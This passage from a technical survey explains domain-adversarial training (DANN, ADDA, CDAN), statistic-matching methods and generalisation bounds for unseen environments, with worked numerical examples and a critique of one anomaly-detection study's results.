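so the step takes it to 0.98, where ordinary training would have taken it to 0.97. The table repeats the step for other values of $\lambda$. The last two columns multiply each gradient by the change in the weight, which approximates the change in each loss.

| $\lambda$ | Gradient received | New weight | Change in label loss | Change in domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
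| 0 | 0.30 | 0.97 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.98 | −0.006 | −0.004 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 1.03 | +0.009 | +0.006 |

At $\lambda=0.5$, the step still makes the environments slightly easier to distinguish, but less so than ordinary training would. This weight starts to remove environment information only when $\lambda$ is above 1.5, and each step then also makes the activity predictions worse.

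A real backbone has many weights, and the two gradients conflict at only some of them. Suppose a second weight has a task gradient of 0.10 and a domain gradient of −0.30. With $\lambda=0.5$, its combined gradient is $0.10+0.15=0.25$. Updating both weights now lowers the label loss by about 0.0085 and raises the domain loss by about 0.0035, as intended. How well DANN works therefore depends partly on whether training can change the backbone's environment information without disturbing its class information.

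The reversal weight usually changes during training. Early on, the domain classifier is untrained and its gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised $\lambda$ gradually:

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1,$$

where $p$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The weight reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point. In the 2014 updates, $\lambda$ scales only the gradient that reaches the backbone, so the domain classifier learns at full speed from the beginning. The 2015 updates also scale the domain classifier's own step by $\lambda$. With this schedule, that version would leave the domain classifier almost untrained at first.

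Ganin and Lempitsky tested the method on small convolutional networks that recognised digits and traffic signs.

| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Ordinary training | Gradient reversal | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The same digits blended with photographs | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Computer-generated numbers | Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
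| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Computer-generated traffic signs | Photographed traffic signs | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

The method closed between 29% and 66% of the gap to a network trained with target labels, but it failed when the source was MNIST and the target was SVHN. Ganin and Lempitsky observed that a network trained only on MNIST kept the features of the two datasets well apart, whereas one trained on the more varied SVHN mixed them. They think this probably explains why adaptation failed from MNIST to SVHN but not in the other direction.

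### Several sources, and no target data

With more than two environments, the domain classifier needs one output per environment. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses this version and attaches a separate domain classifier to each of several layers. For a sample from environment $e_i$, the loss is

$$L_d^i=-\log D_{e_i}(z_i),$$

where $D_{e_i}(z_i)$ is the probability that the domain classifier gives to the correct environment. The reversal layer stays the same. If three rooms supply equal numbers of samples and the features contain no information about the room, the best the classifier can do is give each room a probability of 1/3. Its loss is then $\log 3\approx1.10$ and its accuracy is 33%.

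If the Wi-Fi system from the first section were also trained on unlabelled recordings from the fourth room, its domain classifier would have a fourth output. Without those recordings, the classifier has three outputs, and training makes only the features from the three source rooms alike.

Suppose one feature follows the background signal, which differs among the first three rooms. The domain classifier can use this feature to tell the rooms apart, so the reversed gradient weakens it. Another feature has the same distribution in all three rooms but shifts in the fourth, because only that room has a metal cabinet. This feature doesn't help the domain classifier, so the reversed gradient doesn't weaken it, and the label classifier can still rely on it heavily. Source alignment therefore helps with a new room only to the extent that the new room differs from the source rooms in the ways they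 already differ from one another.

### A test on held-out networks

*An Adversarial Zero-Shot Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (Rezakhani, Seyfi and Afghah, 2026) applies the version without target data to traffic from Internet of Things devices. The detector is an LSTM autoencoder, a recurrent network that compresses a sequence of traffic records into a vector $z$ and reconstructs the sequence from it. The network should be worse at reconstructing traffic unlike its training data, so a large reconstruction error is a sign of an attack or a fault.

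Training has two phases. In the first, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal traffic from one source network. In the second, a domain classifier with gradient reversal aligns the features of that network with those of a second source network, while a contrastive loss pulls the vectors of similar traffic patterns together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. The second phase has no reconstruction term, so nothing in its loss directly preserves the skill learned in the first. The detector then scores each sequence from a third network, which it has never seen, by

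$$s(x)=\alpha\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+(1-\alpha)\lVert z-\bar z_s\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $\bar z_s$ is the average vector of normal source traffic, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Sequences that score above a threshold count as anomalies.

Rezakhani and colleagues tested 44 combinations of two source networks and one held-out network, drawn from six datasets. They compared the detector with DACAD, an earlier method that adapts with a contrastive loss.

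| Held-out network | Combinations | Accuracy with gradient reversal | Accuracy of DACAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.389–0.691 |
| CICIDS2018 | 10 | 0.833–0.958 | 0.410–0.755 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 10 | 0.812–0.854 | 0.632–0.989 |
| TON-IoT | 7 | 0.479 | 0.563–0.984 |
| ACI-IoT-2023 | 7 | 0.333 | 0.418–0.564 |

The detector beat DACAD in exactly half of the combinations. Rezakhani and colleagues took this as a sign that the two methods complement each other and that alignment works when the held-out network resembles the sources.

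The scores are too odd to support that reading. On TON-IoT and on ACI-IoT-2023, every pair of source networks gave identical results on every metric. In all 34 combinations with an imperfect score, the published rates imply that the detector flagged two-thirds of the test sequences, and they are consistent with test samples as small as 48 sequences. If a detector always flags a fixed share of sequences, its accuracy depends heavily on how many anomalies the sample contains. The ACI-IoT-2023 results, with a recall of zero and an accuracy equal to one minus the false-alarm rate, are only possible if that sample contained essentially no anomalies, although attacks make up 95% of the full dataset. Any detector that flagged two-thirds of a sample with no anomalies would have an accuracy of 0.333, with or without domain alignment.

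The study also has no ablation that trains the same network on the same data without the reversed gradient. The closest comparison is between training on CICIDS2018, on the industrial dataset WUSTL-IIoT, and on both, with ACI-IoT-2023 as the target. Rezakhani and colleagues report that using both was the most accurate, with 66 missed anomalies and 330 false alarms, and they credit the adversarial alignment. But a second source also adds more varied data, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of the alignment even if its numbers were sound. The numbers also conflict with the main results, where the same combination has an accuracy of 0.333 on a sample with no anomalies to miss. The study clearly shows how to set up source-only alignment, but it gives no usable evidence that the alignment helps a recurrent network.

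### A separate encoder for the target

In a DANN, one backbone has to process both environments. In *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) argue that this can make training harder. Their method, ADDA, gives each environment its own backbone. ADDA first trains a source backbone and a label classifier with ordinary supervised learning, then freezes the backbone. Next, it trains a copy of the backbone on target data until a domain classifier can't distinguish the copy's features from the source features produced by the frozen backbone. At test time, target samples go through the copy and then the original label classifier.

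ADDA also replaces gradient reversal with a different loss. Suppose the domain classifier gives a target sample a probability $D$ of coming from the source. Gradient reversal trains the backbone to minimise $\log(1-D)$, while ADDA minimises $-\log D$. Both losses push $D$ upwards, but ADDA's gives a much larger gradient when the domain classifier is good. At $D=0.01$, for example, the gradient with respect to the classifier's raw output (before it is converted to a probability) has size 0.01 under gradient reversal and 0.99 under ADDA's loss. Ganin and Lempitsky had tried a similar loss with a shared backbone and saw no significant improvement.

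Freezing the source features gives the target backbone a fixed distribution to match. But ADDA can't be used for domain generalisation without modification, because training its target backbone requires target data.

### Conditioning on the predicted label

DANN aligns the features of two environments without regard to class, so it can match the walking samples of one room with the sitting samples of another. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with CDAN, which gives the domain classifier the outer product $z\otimes\hat y$ of the features and the predicted class probabilities. For $z=(2,1)$ and $\hat y=(0.9,0.1)$, this is the four numbers 1.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. When a prediction is confident, the product is close to a copy of $z$ in the positions for the predicted class and zeros in the positions for the other classes, so the domain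 classifier can compare the environments class by class.

An uncertain prediction may put a sample in the wrong class. One variant of CDAN therefore weights each sample by $1+e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. A sample with a fully confident prediction gets a weight of 2, and one whose prediction is spread evenly over 31 classes gets 1.03.

Long and colleagues compared these methods using ResNet-50, a pretrained convolutional network, on photographs and drawings of everyday objects from Office-31, which has 31 classes, and Office-Home, which has 65. All the adaptation methods could use unlabelled images from the target domain.

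| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Matching by MMD, explained below | 80.4% | 56.3% |
| DANN | 82.2% | 57.6% |
| ADDA | 82.9% | not reported |
| CDAN | 86.6% | 63.8% |
| CDAN with entropy weights | 87.7% | 65.8% |

CDAN's lead over DANN is larger on Office-Home, which fits Long and colleagues' view that aligning domains without regard to class works less well when there are many classes. Some of the baseline scores come from earlier papers, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

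The reason conditioning helps is less clear. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that CDAN and DANN have the same objective if their domain classifiers have unlimited capacity and the same label classifier serves both environments. The network computes the prediction $\hat y$ from $z$, so a powerful enough domain classifier could compute it too. Conditioning also doesn't correct confident mistakes. If walking in the new room produces the features that sitting produced in the old one, the network predicts sitting, and the domain classifier receives a pair of features and prediction that also occurred in the old room. CDAN's advantage must therefore come from the limits of real domain classifiers and how they are trained.

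### Matching statistics directly

A formula that measures how far apart two sets of features are can also replace the domain classifier. The training loss is then $L_y$ plus a multiple of that distance, and training adjusts all the weights together to minimise this loss.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares averages. Its simplest form is the distance between the mean feature vectors of the two environments. The more general form uses a kernel $k$, a function that measures the similarity of two feature vectors:

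$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(z_S,z'_S)}+\overline{k(z_T,z'_T)}-2\,\overline{k(z_S,z_T)}.$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of samples. The result is near zero when samples from different environments are, on average, as similar as samples from the same one. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, MMD can detect differences in the whole shape of the distributions. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) applies MMD to several of the last layers of a convolutional network, using several kernels at once. The MMD scores in the table above, which Long and colleagues report, are for this method.

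CORAL compares covariances, which record how strongly each pair of features varies together. For $d$ features with covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$, the loss that Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, use is

$$L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac1{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Comparing means can miss a difference that the CORAL loss detects, and vice versa. Suppose two features are always equal in one room, either $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and always opposite in another, either $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, with both pairs equally likely in each room. The mean is $(0,0)$ in both rooms, so comparing means shows no difference. The covariance between the features is $+1$ in the first room and $-1$ in the second, which gives a CORAL loss of 0.5. If the second room instead had the first room's features with 5 added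 to each, the means would differ but the CORAL loss would be zero.

These methods are simpler to run than adversarial ones because they have no opposing network to train, and they can perform as well. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained a transformer on simulated gamma-ray spectra to identify radioactive isotopes, and aligned its features with those of unlabelled measurements from a real detector. Alignment with MMD raised the transformer's accuracy on the real detector from 75.4% to 90.4%. Among the seven adaptation methods they compared, MMD and domain-adversarial training gave the most consistent gains. For domain generalisation, the same formulas apply to pairs of source environments.

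### How the training fails

A domain classifier that is too weak leaves environment information in the backbone's features. In the example with equal and opposite features, a linear domain classifier can do no better than give every sample a probability of 50%, and it sends no gradient to the backbone. A classifier with one hidden layer could identify the room every time. A high domain-classifier error can therefore mean either that the environments are alike or that the classifier is poor. This ambiguity weakens the test that Ganin and Lempitsky suggest for choosing settings without target labels, which looks for low source error together with high domain-classifier error. Long and colleagues add that even a fully confused domain classifier does not guarantee that the distributions match. A better check is to freeze the backbone and train a new, stronger classifier on its features, much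 as Kaya and colleagues did for their two sandboxes.

A domain classifier that is too strong causes the opposite problem. Each sample's gradient is proportional to the probability the classifier gives to the wrong environment, so once the classifier is correctly 99% sure of every sample, almost no gradient reaches the backbone. Tzeng and colleagues warn that this can happen early in training. In a batch like this, a single outlier that the classifier confidently assigns to the wrong environment can have a gradient 99 times as large as a typical sample's. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes the resulting instability and a remedy from earlier work, capping the size of the domain classifier's gradient.

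Training can also go round in circles, because the backbone and the domain classifier move in response to each other. Take the simplest possible contest, a loss $E=ab$ in which one side adjusts $a$ to lower it and the other adjusts $b$ to raise it. The balance point is $a=b=0$. With learning rate $\mu$, one simultaneous step gives

$$a\leftarrow a-\mu b,\qquad b\leftarrow b+\mu a,$$

and $a^2+b^2$ grows by a factor of $1+\mu^2$. The two values spiral away from the balance point, and with $\mu=0.1$ they are 64% further from it after 100 steps. Real networks have other terms in the loss that can damp this motion, but the final checkpoint may still depend on where in a cycle training stopped. Tzeng and colleagues point out that ADDA's loss would itself cause oscillation if both environments' features could move, since the domain classifier could simply swap its answers. Freezing the source backbone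 avoids this.

Finally, alignment can remove class information along with environment information. Sun and Saenko rely on the label loss to stop the network from giving every sample the same vector, but this helps less when class and environment are correlated. Suppose people walk in 90% of the recordings from a hall and 10% of those from an office, and sit in the rest. Features that identify the activity perfectly also identify the room 90% of the time, so the reversed gradient pushes the network away from them. If the features had exactly the same distribution in both rooms, the network would have to predict walking equally often in both, and its average error could not be below 40%. Balancing the activities in each batch can avoid the conflict, but it requires labels for both rooms, and in domain adaptation the target has none.

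CDAN's class-by-class comparison is meant to reduce such damage, but it makes training depend on the label classifier's predictions. In *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification*, Dileep, Sharma and Rajan (2026) trained networks to recognise places such as parks and metro stations from sound recorded on one device, then adapted them to five other devices using unlabelled recordings. CDAN raised accuracy for both of their convolutional networks on every device but failed to converge on a pretrained transformer. The transformer's label classifier collapsed during training. Dileep and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that its predictions varied too much to guide the domain classifier.

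DANN raised the transformer's accuracy by 8 to 13 percentage points on four devices and by half a point on the fifth. On the smaller convolutional network, which had no pretraining, it raised accuracy from 25% to 55% for one device but lowered it for two others, from 25% to 20% and from 24% to 18%. Those drops amount to 16 and 19 of the 330 test clips per device. CDAN, which also gives the domain classifier the predicted labels, raised accuracy on those two devices to 48% and 26%, so the small network could adapt to them at least to some extent.

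## What can matching the training environments guarantee for an unseen one?

Even when domain-adversarial training reduces the domain classifier to guessing, the network can still fail in a new room. Learning theory helps explain why. Its central result, which Ganin and colleagues cite as the motivation for DANN, concerns one source environment and one known target. Later work extends the result to targets from which no data exist, but the extension includes a quantity that cannot be measured from source data.

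### The bound for a known target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider problems with two classes, such as attack and benign. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, for example all linear classifiers on a feature vector. Then every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda.$$

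The left side is the target error, and the first term on the right is the source error. The last term, $\lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}[\epsilon_S(h')+\epsilon_T(h')]$, is the combined error of the best joint classifier. It is large when no single classifier in $\mathcal H$ works in both environments, for example when a metal cabinet makes sitting down look like picking something up. Measuring $\lambda$ requires target labels.

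The middle term is a divergence between the two environments' inputs. The basic version, the $\mathcal H$-divergence, is

$$d_{\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_S[h(x)=1]-\Pr_T[h(x)=1]\big|.$$

The $\mathcal H$-divergence is twice the largest difference in how often any one classifier in $\mathcal H$ outputs 1 in the two environments, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The bound uses the same formula with $\mathcal H$ replaced by $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$, the set of functions that output 1 exactly where two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. The rate at which two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree can therefore change by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ between environments.

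That fact gives a short proof. Let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier, and let $\epsilon_T(h,h^*)$ be the share of target samples on which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. If $h$ is wrong on a sample, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon_T(h)&\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_T(h,h^*)\\&\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}\\&\le\epsilon_T(h^*)+\epsilon_S(h^*)+\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}.\end{aligned}$$

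The first two terms of the last line add up to $\lambda$.

A domain classifier can estimate the divergence without class labels. With equal numbers of samples from the two environments, if the best domain classifier has accuracy $a$, the estimated divergence is $2(2a-1)$, and the bound includes half of it.

| Accuracy of the best domain classifier | Divergence | Added to the bound on target error |
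|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.4 | 20 points |
| 75% | 1.0 | 50 points |
| 95% | 1.8 | 90 points |

If the source error is 5%, the domain classifier's accuracy is 60% and $\lambda$ is 3%, the target error is at most 28%. If the classifier's accuracy is 95%, the limit rises to 98%, which is too high to be useful. A trained domain classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, which would make the estimated limit too low.

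Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term to the bound. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features with 5,000 unlabelled samples per environment, roughly the size of Ben-David and colleagues' experiment, this term is almost 10, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore unsuitable for forecasting error rates, and Ben-David and colleagues did not use it that way. It is more useful for showing which quantities matter.

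### Extending the bound to an unseen environment

Without data from the fourth room, a domain classifier can compare only the first three. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) worked out what those comparisons can control for mixtures of the source environments. Drawing a sample from a mixture means picking a source at random with fixed probabilities, say 30% for room 1 and 70% for room 2, and then taking a recording from that room. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the sources.

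Aligning the sources also aligns their mixtures with one another. If no two sources have a divergence above $\rho$, then no two mixtures do either. The probability of any event under a mixture is a weighted average of its probabilities under the sources, so two mixtures can't differ on that probability by more than the two sources that differ most.

For an unseen environment $U$, the bound needs one more step, from $U$ to the nearest mixture $\bar D$. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, give a version with the same constants as the original bound:

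$$\epsilon_U(h)\ \le\ \sum_i\varphi_i\,\epsilon_i(h)+\tfrac12\rho+\tfrac12\gamma+\sum_i\varphi_i\lambda_i .$$

The weights $\varphi_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, $\epsilon_i$ is the error on source $i$, and $\rho$ is now the largest $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence between two sources. The new quantity $\gamma$ is the divergence between $U$ and the nearest mixture, and $\lambda_i$ is the error of the best joint classifier for source $i$ and $U$.

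The first two terms can be measured from source data, and alignment reduces the second. When Kaya and colleagues matched features across two sandboxes, a separate classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 94% to 74%. If each sandbox supplied half the traces, that cuts the estimate of $\tfrac12\rho$ from 88 points to 48. The bound was useless before this large reduction and remains close to useless after it. Neither the measurement nor the alignment involves $\gamma$ or $\lambda_i$, which depend on the real machines.

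Some papers remove $\gamma$ by assumption. *Moment Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources. This can be reasonable if a company merges two office networks and the detector's training data came from both, since the combined traffic may be close to a mixture. Data from a new room or a new brand of phone rarely fits the assumption.

### A room halfway between two others is not a mixture

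An environment can have values between those of the training environments and still lie outside their convex hull, which contains only mixtures of their distributions. Suppose the background signal level is always 0 in room 1, always 1 in room 2 and always 0.5 in a new room. An equal mixture of rooms 1 and 2 has an average level of 0.5, but half its recordings are at 0 and half are at 1. No mixture of the two rooms, in any proportions, contains a recording at 0.5, so the new room is outside their convex hull.

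The divergence between the new room and every mixture is therefore at its maximum, even when $\mathcal H$ contains only very simple classifiers, such as thresholds on the signal level. Thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 disagree exactly on the levels between them. That interval contains all of the new room's signals and none of the other rooms' signals, so $\gamma=2$ and the bound allows an error of 100%.

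Aligning the sources may or may not fix this. Suppose the backbone computes one feature $z$ from the signal level $x$, along with other features that identify the activity.

| Feature | Room 1 ($x=0$) | Room 2 ($x=1$) | New room ($x=0.5$) | $\rho$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z=x$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| $z=x(1-x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| $z=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third features both align the source rooms perfectly, so a domain classifier trained on those rooms cannot use either feature to tell them apart. Only the third also aligns the new room, but nothing in the source data favours it over the second. A network with the second feature would not necessarily fail in the new room, because its label classifier might ignore $z$, but the bound offers no protection if the classifier uses $z$.

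Sicilia and colleagues show that the set of reference environments can be widened from mixtures of the sources to any distribution whose divergence from each source is at most $\rho$. If signal levels are spread evenly from 0 to 2 in one room and from 2 to 4 in another, a room with levels from 1 to 3 is not a mixture of them but belongs to the wider set. However, the guarantee is no better in this example, because a domain classifier can separate the two source rooms perfectly, which makes $\tfrac12\rho$ alone 100 points.

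Aligning the sources also shrinks the wider set, whose size depends on $\rho$, so a new room that used to be inside it may end up outside. Sicilia and colleagues therefore add a training step that keeps the sources diverse while DANN aligns them. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude from $\gamma$ that varied source environments matter as well as large amounts of data, because variety makes it more likely that a new environment lies close to some mixture of the sources.

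### When invariant features force errors

The bound also contains $\lambda$, which researchers usually assume is small. It may be small for the raw inputs but large for the features, because the backbone can produce features on which no single rule works well in both environments.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single number as input. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the upper half are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the lower half are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no mistakes in either environment. If the backbone adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no domain classifier can do better than guessing. But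 the positives are still in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any classifier that uses these features is right about a given value in one environment and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source gets every target input wrong.

*Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts this example to four environments, two of them sources. The backbone aligns the two sources in a way that reverses the labels between them, so the errors again add up to 100%. The example is a weaker warning about domain generalisation than the original, because both aligned environments now have labels. The average source error would be 50%, and ordinary label loss would push the network away from this solution. The dangerous case is one where the labelling rule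 is the same in all the sources but different in the new room, because source data give no sign of the difference.

#### Different class proportions

Zhao and colleagues also prove that invariance has a cost whenever the classes occur in different proportions. A simpler version of their argument gives a stronger result. Suppose attacks make up 50% of the records in one network and 90% in another, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both. As with walking in the hall and the office earlier, the classifier must then predict "attack" equally often in both networks. Call that rate $p$. Then

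$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon_1&\ge|p-0.5|,\\ \epsilon_2&\ge|p-0.9|,\\ \epsilon_1+\epsilon_2&\ge|0.9-0.5|=0.4.\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines hold because the classifier makes at least as many mistakes as the difference between the predicted and true number of attacks. The third is the triangle inequality. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 40 percentage points, whatever the backbone. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the first network, its error rate on the second is at least 40%.

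Zhao and colleagues' own theorem measures the difference in proportions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and guarantees only that the errors in this example sum to at least about 7 points. The proportions differ far more between some real datasets. With perfectly invariant features, the errors on BoT-IoT (99.6% attacks) and UNSW-NB15 (4% attacks) would sum to at least 95.6 points.

The minimum error is lower when the features are only partly invariant. If the features have an $\mathcal H$-divergence of $d_{\mathcal H}$, the predicted attack rates can differ by up to $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$, so the sum of the errors is at least $0.4-\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$. Perfect detection in both networks requires a divergence of at least 0.8, which corresponds to a domain classifier with 70% accuracy. Anyone who knows which records are attacks can reach that accuracy by guessing "second network"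 for attacks and "first network" for the rest. Training that pushes the domain classifier's accuracy below 70% must therefore also cause detection errors.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that learn invariant features while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. This is right when the overall feature distribution is made invariant. The argument doesn't apply to features that are invariant within each class, meaning that attacks look alike in both networks and so does benign traffic. The overall distribution can then shift with the proportion of attacks, and a classifier can still be perfect in both networks.

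In domain generalisation, all the aligned environments have labels, so a developer can balance their classes before aligning them and can see any errors that alignment forces in the source validation score. The new room may still have different class proportions, but this need not cause errors if the features are also invariant within each class there.

Zhao and colleagues tested for this harm in practice by training DANN to transfer between three digit datasets with different class proportions. In all four transfers they plot, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. This matches the theory's prediction, but the runs did not vary the class proportions, so aligning the wrong classes could also have caused the decline.

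Two recent bounds for unseen environments take class proportions into account. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) adds terms for differences in $P(y\mid x)$ and for samples close to the decision boundary. Because ordinary alignment can match the wrong classes, its method aligns predictions class by class rather than aligning the input distributions. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) adds a separate term for shifts in class proportions. Both bounds also contain a distance from the new environment to a mixture of the sources, so they still require an assumption about where the new environment lies.

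### Treating environments as random draws

Another line of theory replaces the mixtures with the assumption that source and target environments are random draws from one large population of environments. Each room is then a single sample, so three training rooms can guarantee little about a fourth.

*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) bounds the expected error on a new environment by the average source error, plus terms for the model's flexibility and for chance. With $n$ source environments, one of the chance terms is $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. At 90% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), this term is about 235 percentage points for three rooms. It falls below 100 points at 17 rooms and below 10 at about 1,660. The constants are pessimistic, but the dependence on $n$ is still informative. At a given confidence level, the term shrinks only with more rooms, so recording for longer in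 the same three does not reduce it.

This bound has no term for divergence between environments, and ordinary training satisfies it. Li and colleagues argue that a new method is theoretically justified only if it provably needs less data than ordinary training or makes specific assumptions that allow its models to extrapolate. Alignment does the latter, by assuming that the differences among the source rooms are the ones that will matter in the next room.

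The number of source environments needed depends on the problem. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume only that some classifier in $\mathcal H$ does reasonably well in every environment. Success in the source environments reveals little about the others if $\mathcal H$ is so flexible that, for any group of environments within a large collection, it contains a classifier that works in that group and fails in the rest of the collection. Dwork and colleagues define the domain shattering dimension as the size of the largest such collection, and prove that it determines the necessary number of source environments up to logarithmic factors. When all the environments are similar under a version of the $\mathcal H$-divergence, the dimension is 1 and a few source environments are enough.

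Their learner achieves this guarantee by minimising the highest source error instead of the average, without aligning anything. The guarantee is stricter than one on average error, since an average of 25% could mean complete failure in one of four environments. They mention one earlier method that learns features adversarially and has a proof for unseen environments, but the proof requires the sources to cover the possible environments closely enough that each new one resembles some source.

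Other results limit what any method can achieve. Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of training environments that any algorithm needs, and attribute the disappointing benchmark results of specialised methods to a shortage of environments. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* studies new environments formed by reweighting known groups of data. It proves that ordinary training, possibly with added noise, is minimax-optimal there, meaning no other method has a better worst-case guarantee. Alignment could still outperform ordinary training on a particular dataset whose shift suits it.

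The newest bound reintroduces invariance but has a similar limitation. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive a guarantee that depends on the curvature of the feature space and on how invariant the features are. They measure invariance by how far any permitted target can lie from the average environment, which a developer with three source rooms can't calculate. They also state that generalising to unrestricted targets is infeasible.

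### What the bounds leave out

All the divergence bounds apply to a fixed feature space. If the classifiers in $\mathcal H$ take features as input, then the source error, the divergences and $\lambda$ all depend on the backbone, and training changes them together. A convolutional network and a transformer with the same values for these quantities would have the same guarantee. The theory does not predict which of them gradient reversal will bring closer to those values, or whether pretraining helps.

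The divergence in the theory also differs from the one that training reduces. The bound concerns disagreements between label classifiers, while DANN trains a separate domain classifier with its own architecture. If the domain classifier can't represent the relevant disagreements, training the features until it can't tell the domains apart does not lower the bound.

In experiments, these quantities track real errors only partly. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. As expected, target errors were higher for sources that a domain classifier could more easily distinguish from clothing. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5, so it could rank the sources but not predict the error.

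In a much larger test, reported in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three datasets in the ordinary way, without alignment. They checked whether the terms of the bound predicted which classifiers would do well in a held-out environment, and found that the terms had limited predictive power. A good joint classifier usually existed, but networks could do well even when source and target features were easy to tell apart. Low divergence is therefore not necessary for good transfer, which is consistent with the bound because it only sets an upper limit on the error. MMD, which measures the distance between environments, was still among the better predictors.

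Vedantam and colleagues used only convolutional networks, from small ones with 386,000 weights to residual networks with 25 million. They explored many training settings rather than many architectures because they considered architecture "arguably a second order effect", an assumption their experiments did not test.

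## Can perturbed or generated data stand in for missing environments?

Adding a suitable source reliably reduces the distance from the sources to an unseen environment, whereas aligning the existing sources doesn't. Developers who can't record in more rooms may therefore try to make the missing data by altering real recordings or training a generative model to produce new ones.

In the earlier example, the background signal level is 0 in room 1, 1 in room 2 and 0.5 in a new room. If a developer copies room 1's recordings and raises the background in each copy by 0.5, the training set will include the new room's background level. Lowering the background by 0.5 would add just as much data but wouldn't help cover the new room. The developer can't tell which change to make without data from the new room, and the methods in this section are largely different ways of guessing it.

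### Searching for samples that raise the loss

Adversarial augmentation picks the changes that the current network handles worst. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from a single source environment. They look for the network with the lowest error under the worst data distribution within a fixed distance of the source. Searching over all such distributions is intractable, so they replace the fixed distance with a penalty, which splits the problem into a separate search for each training sample. For a sample $x_0$ with label $y$, the search looks for

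$$x^\star=\arg\max_x\Big\{\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\lVert z(x)-z(x_0)\rVert^2\Big\},$$

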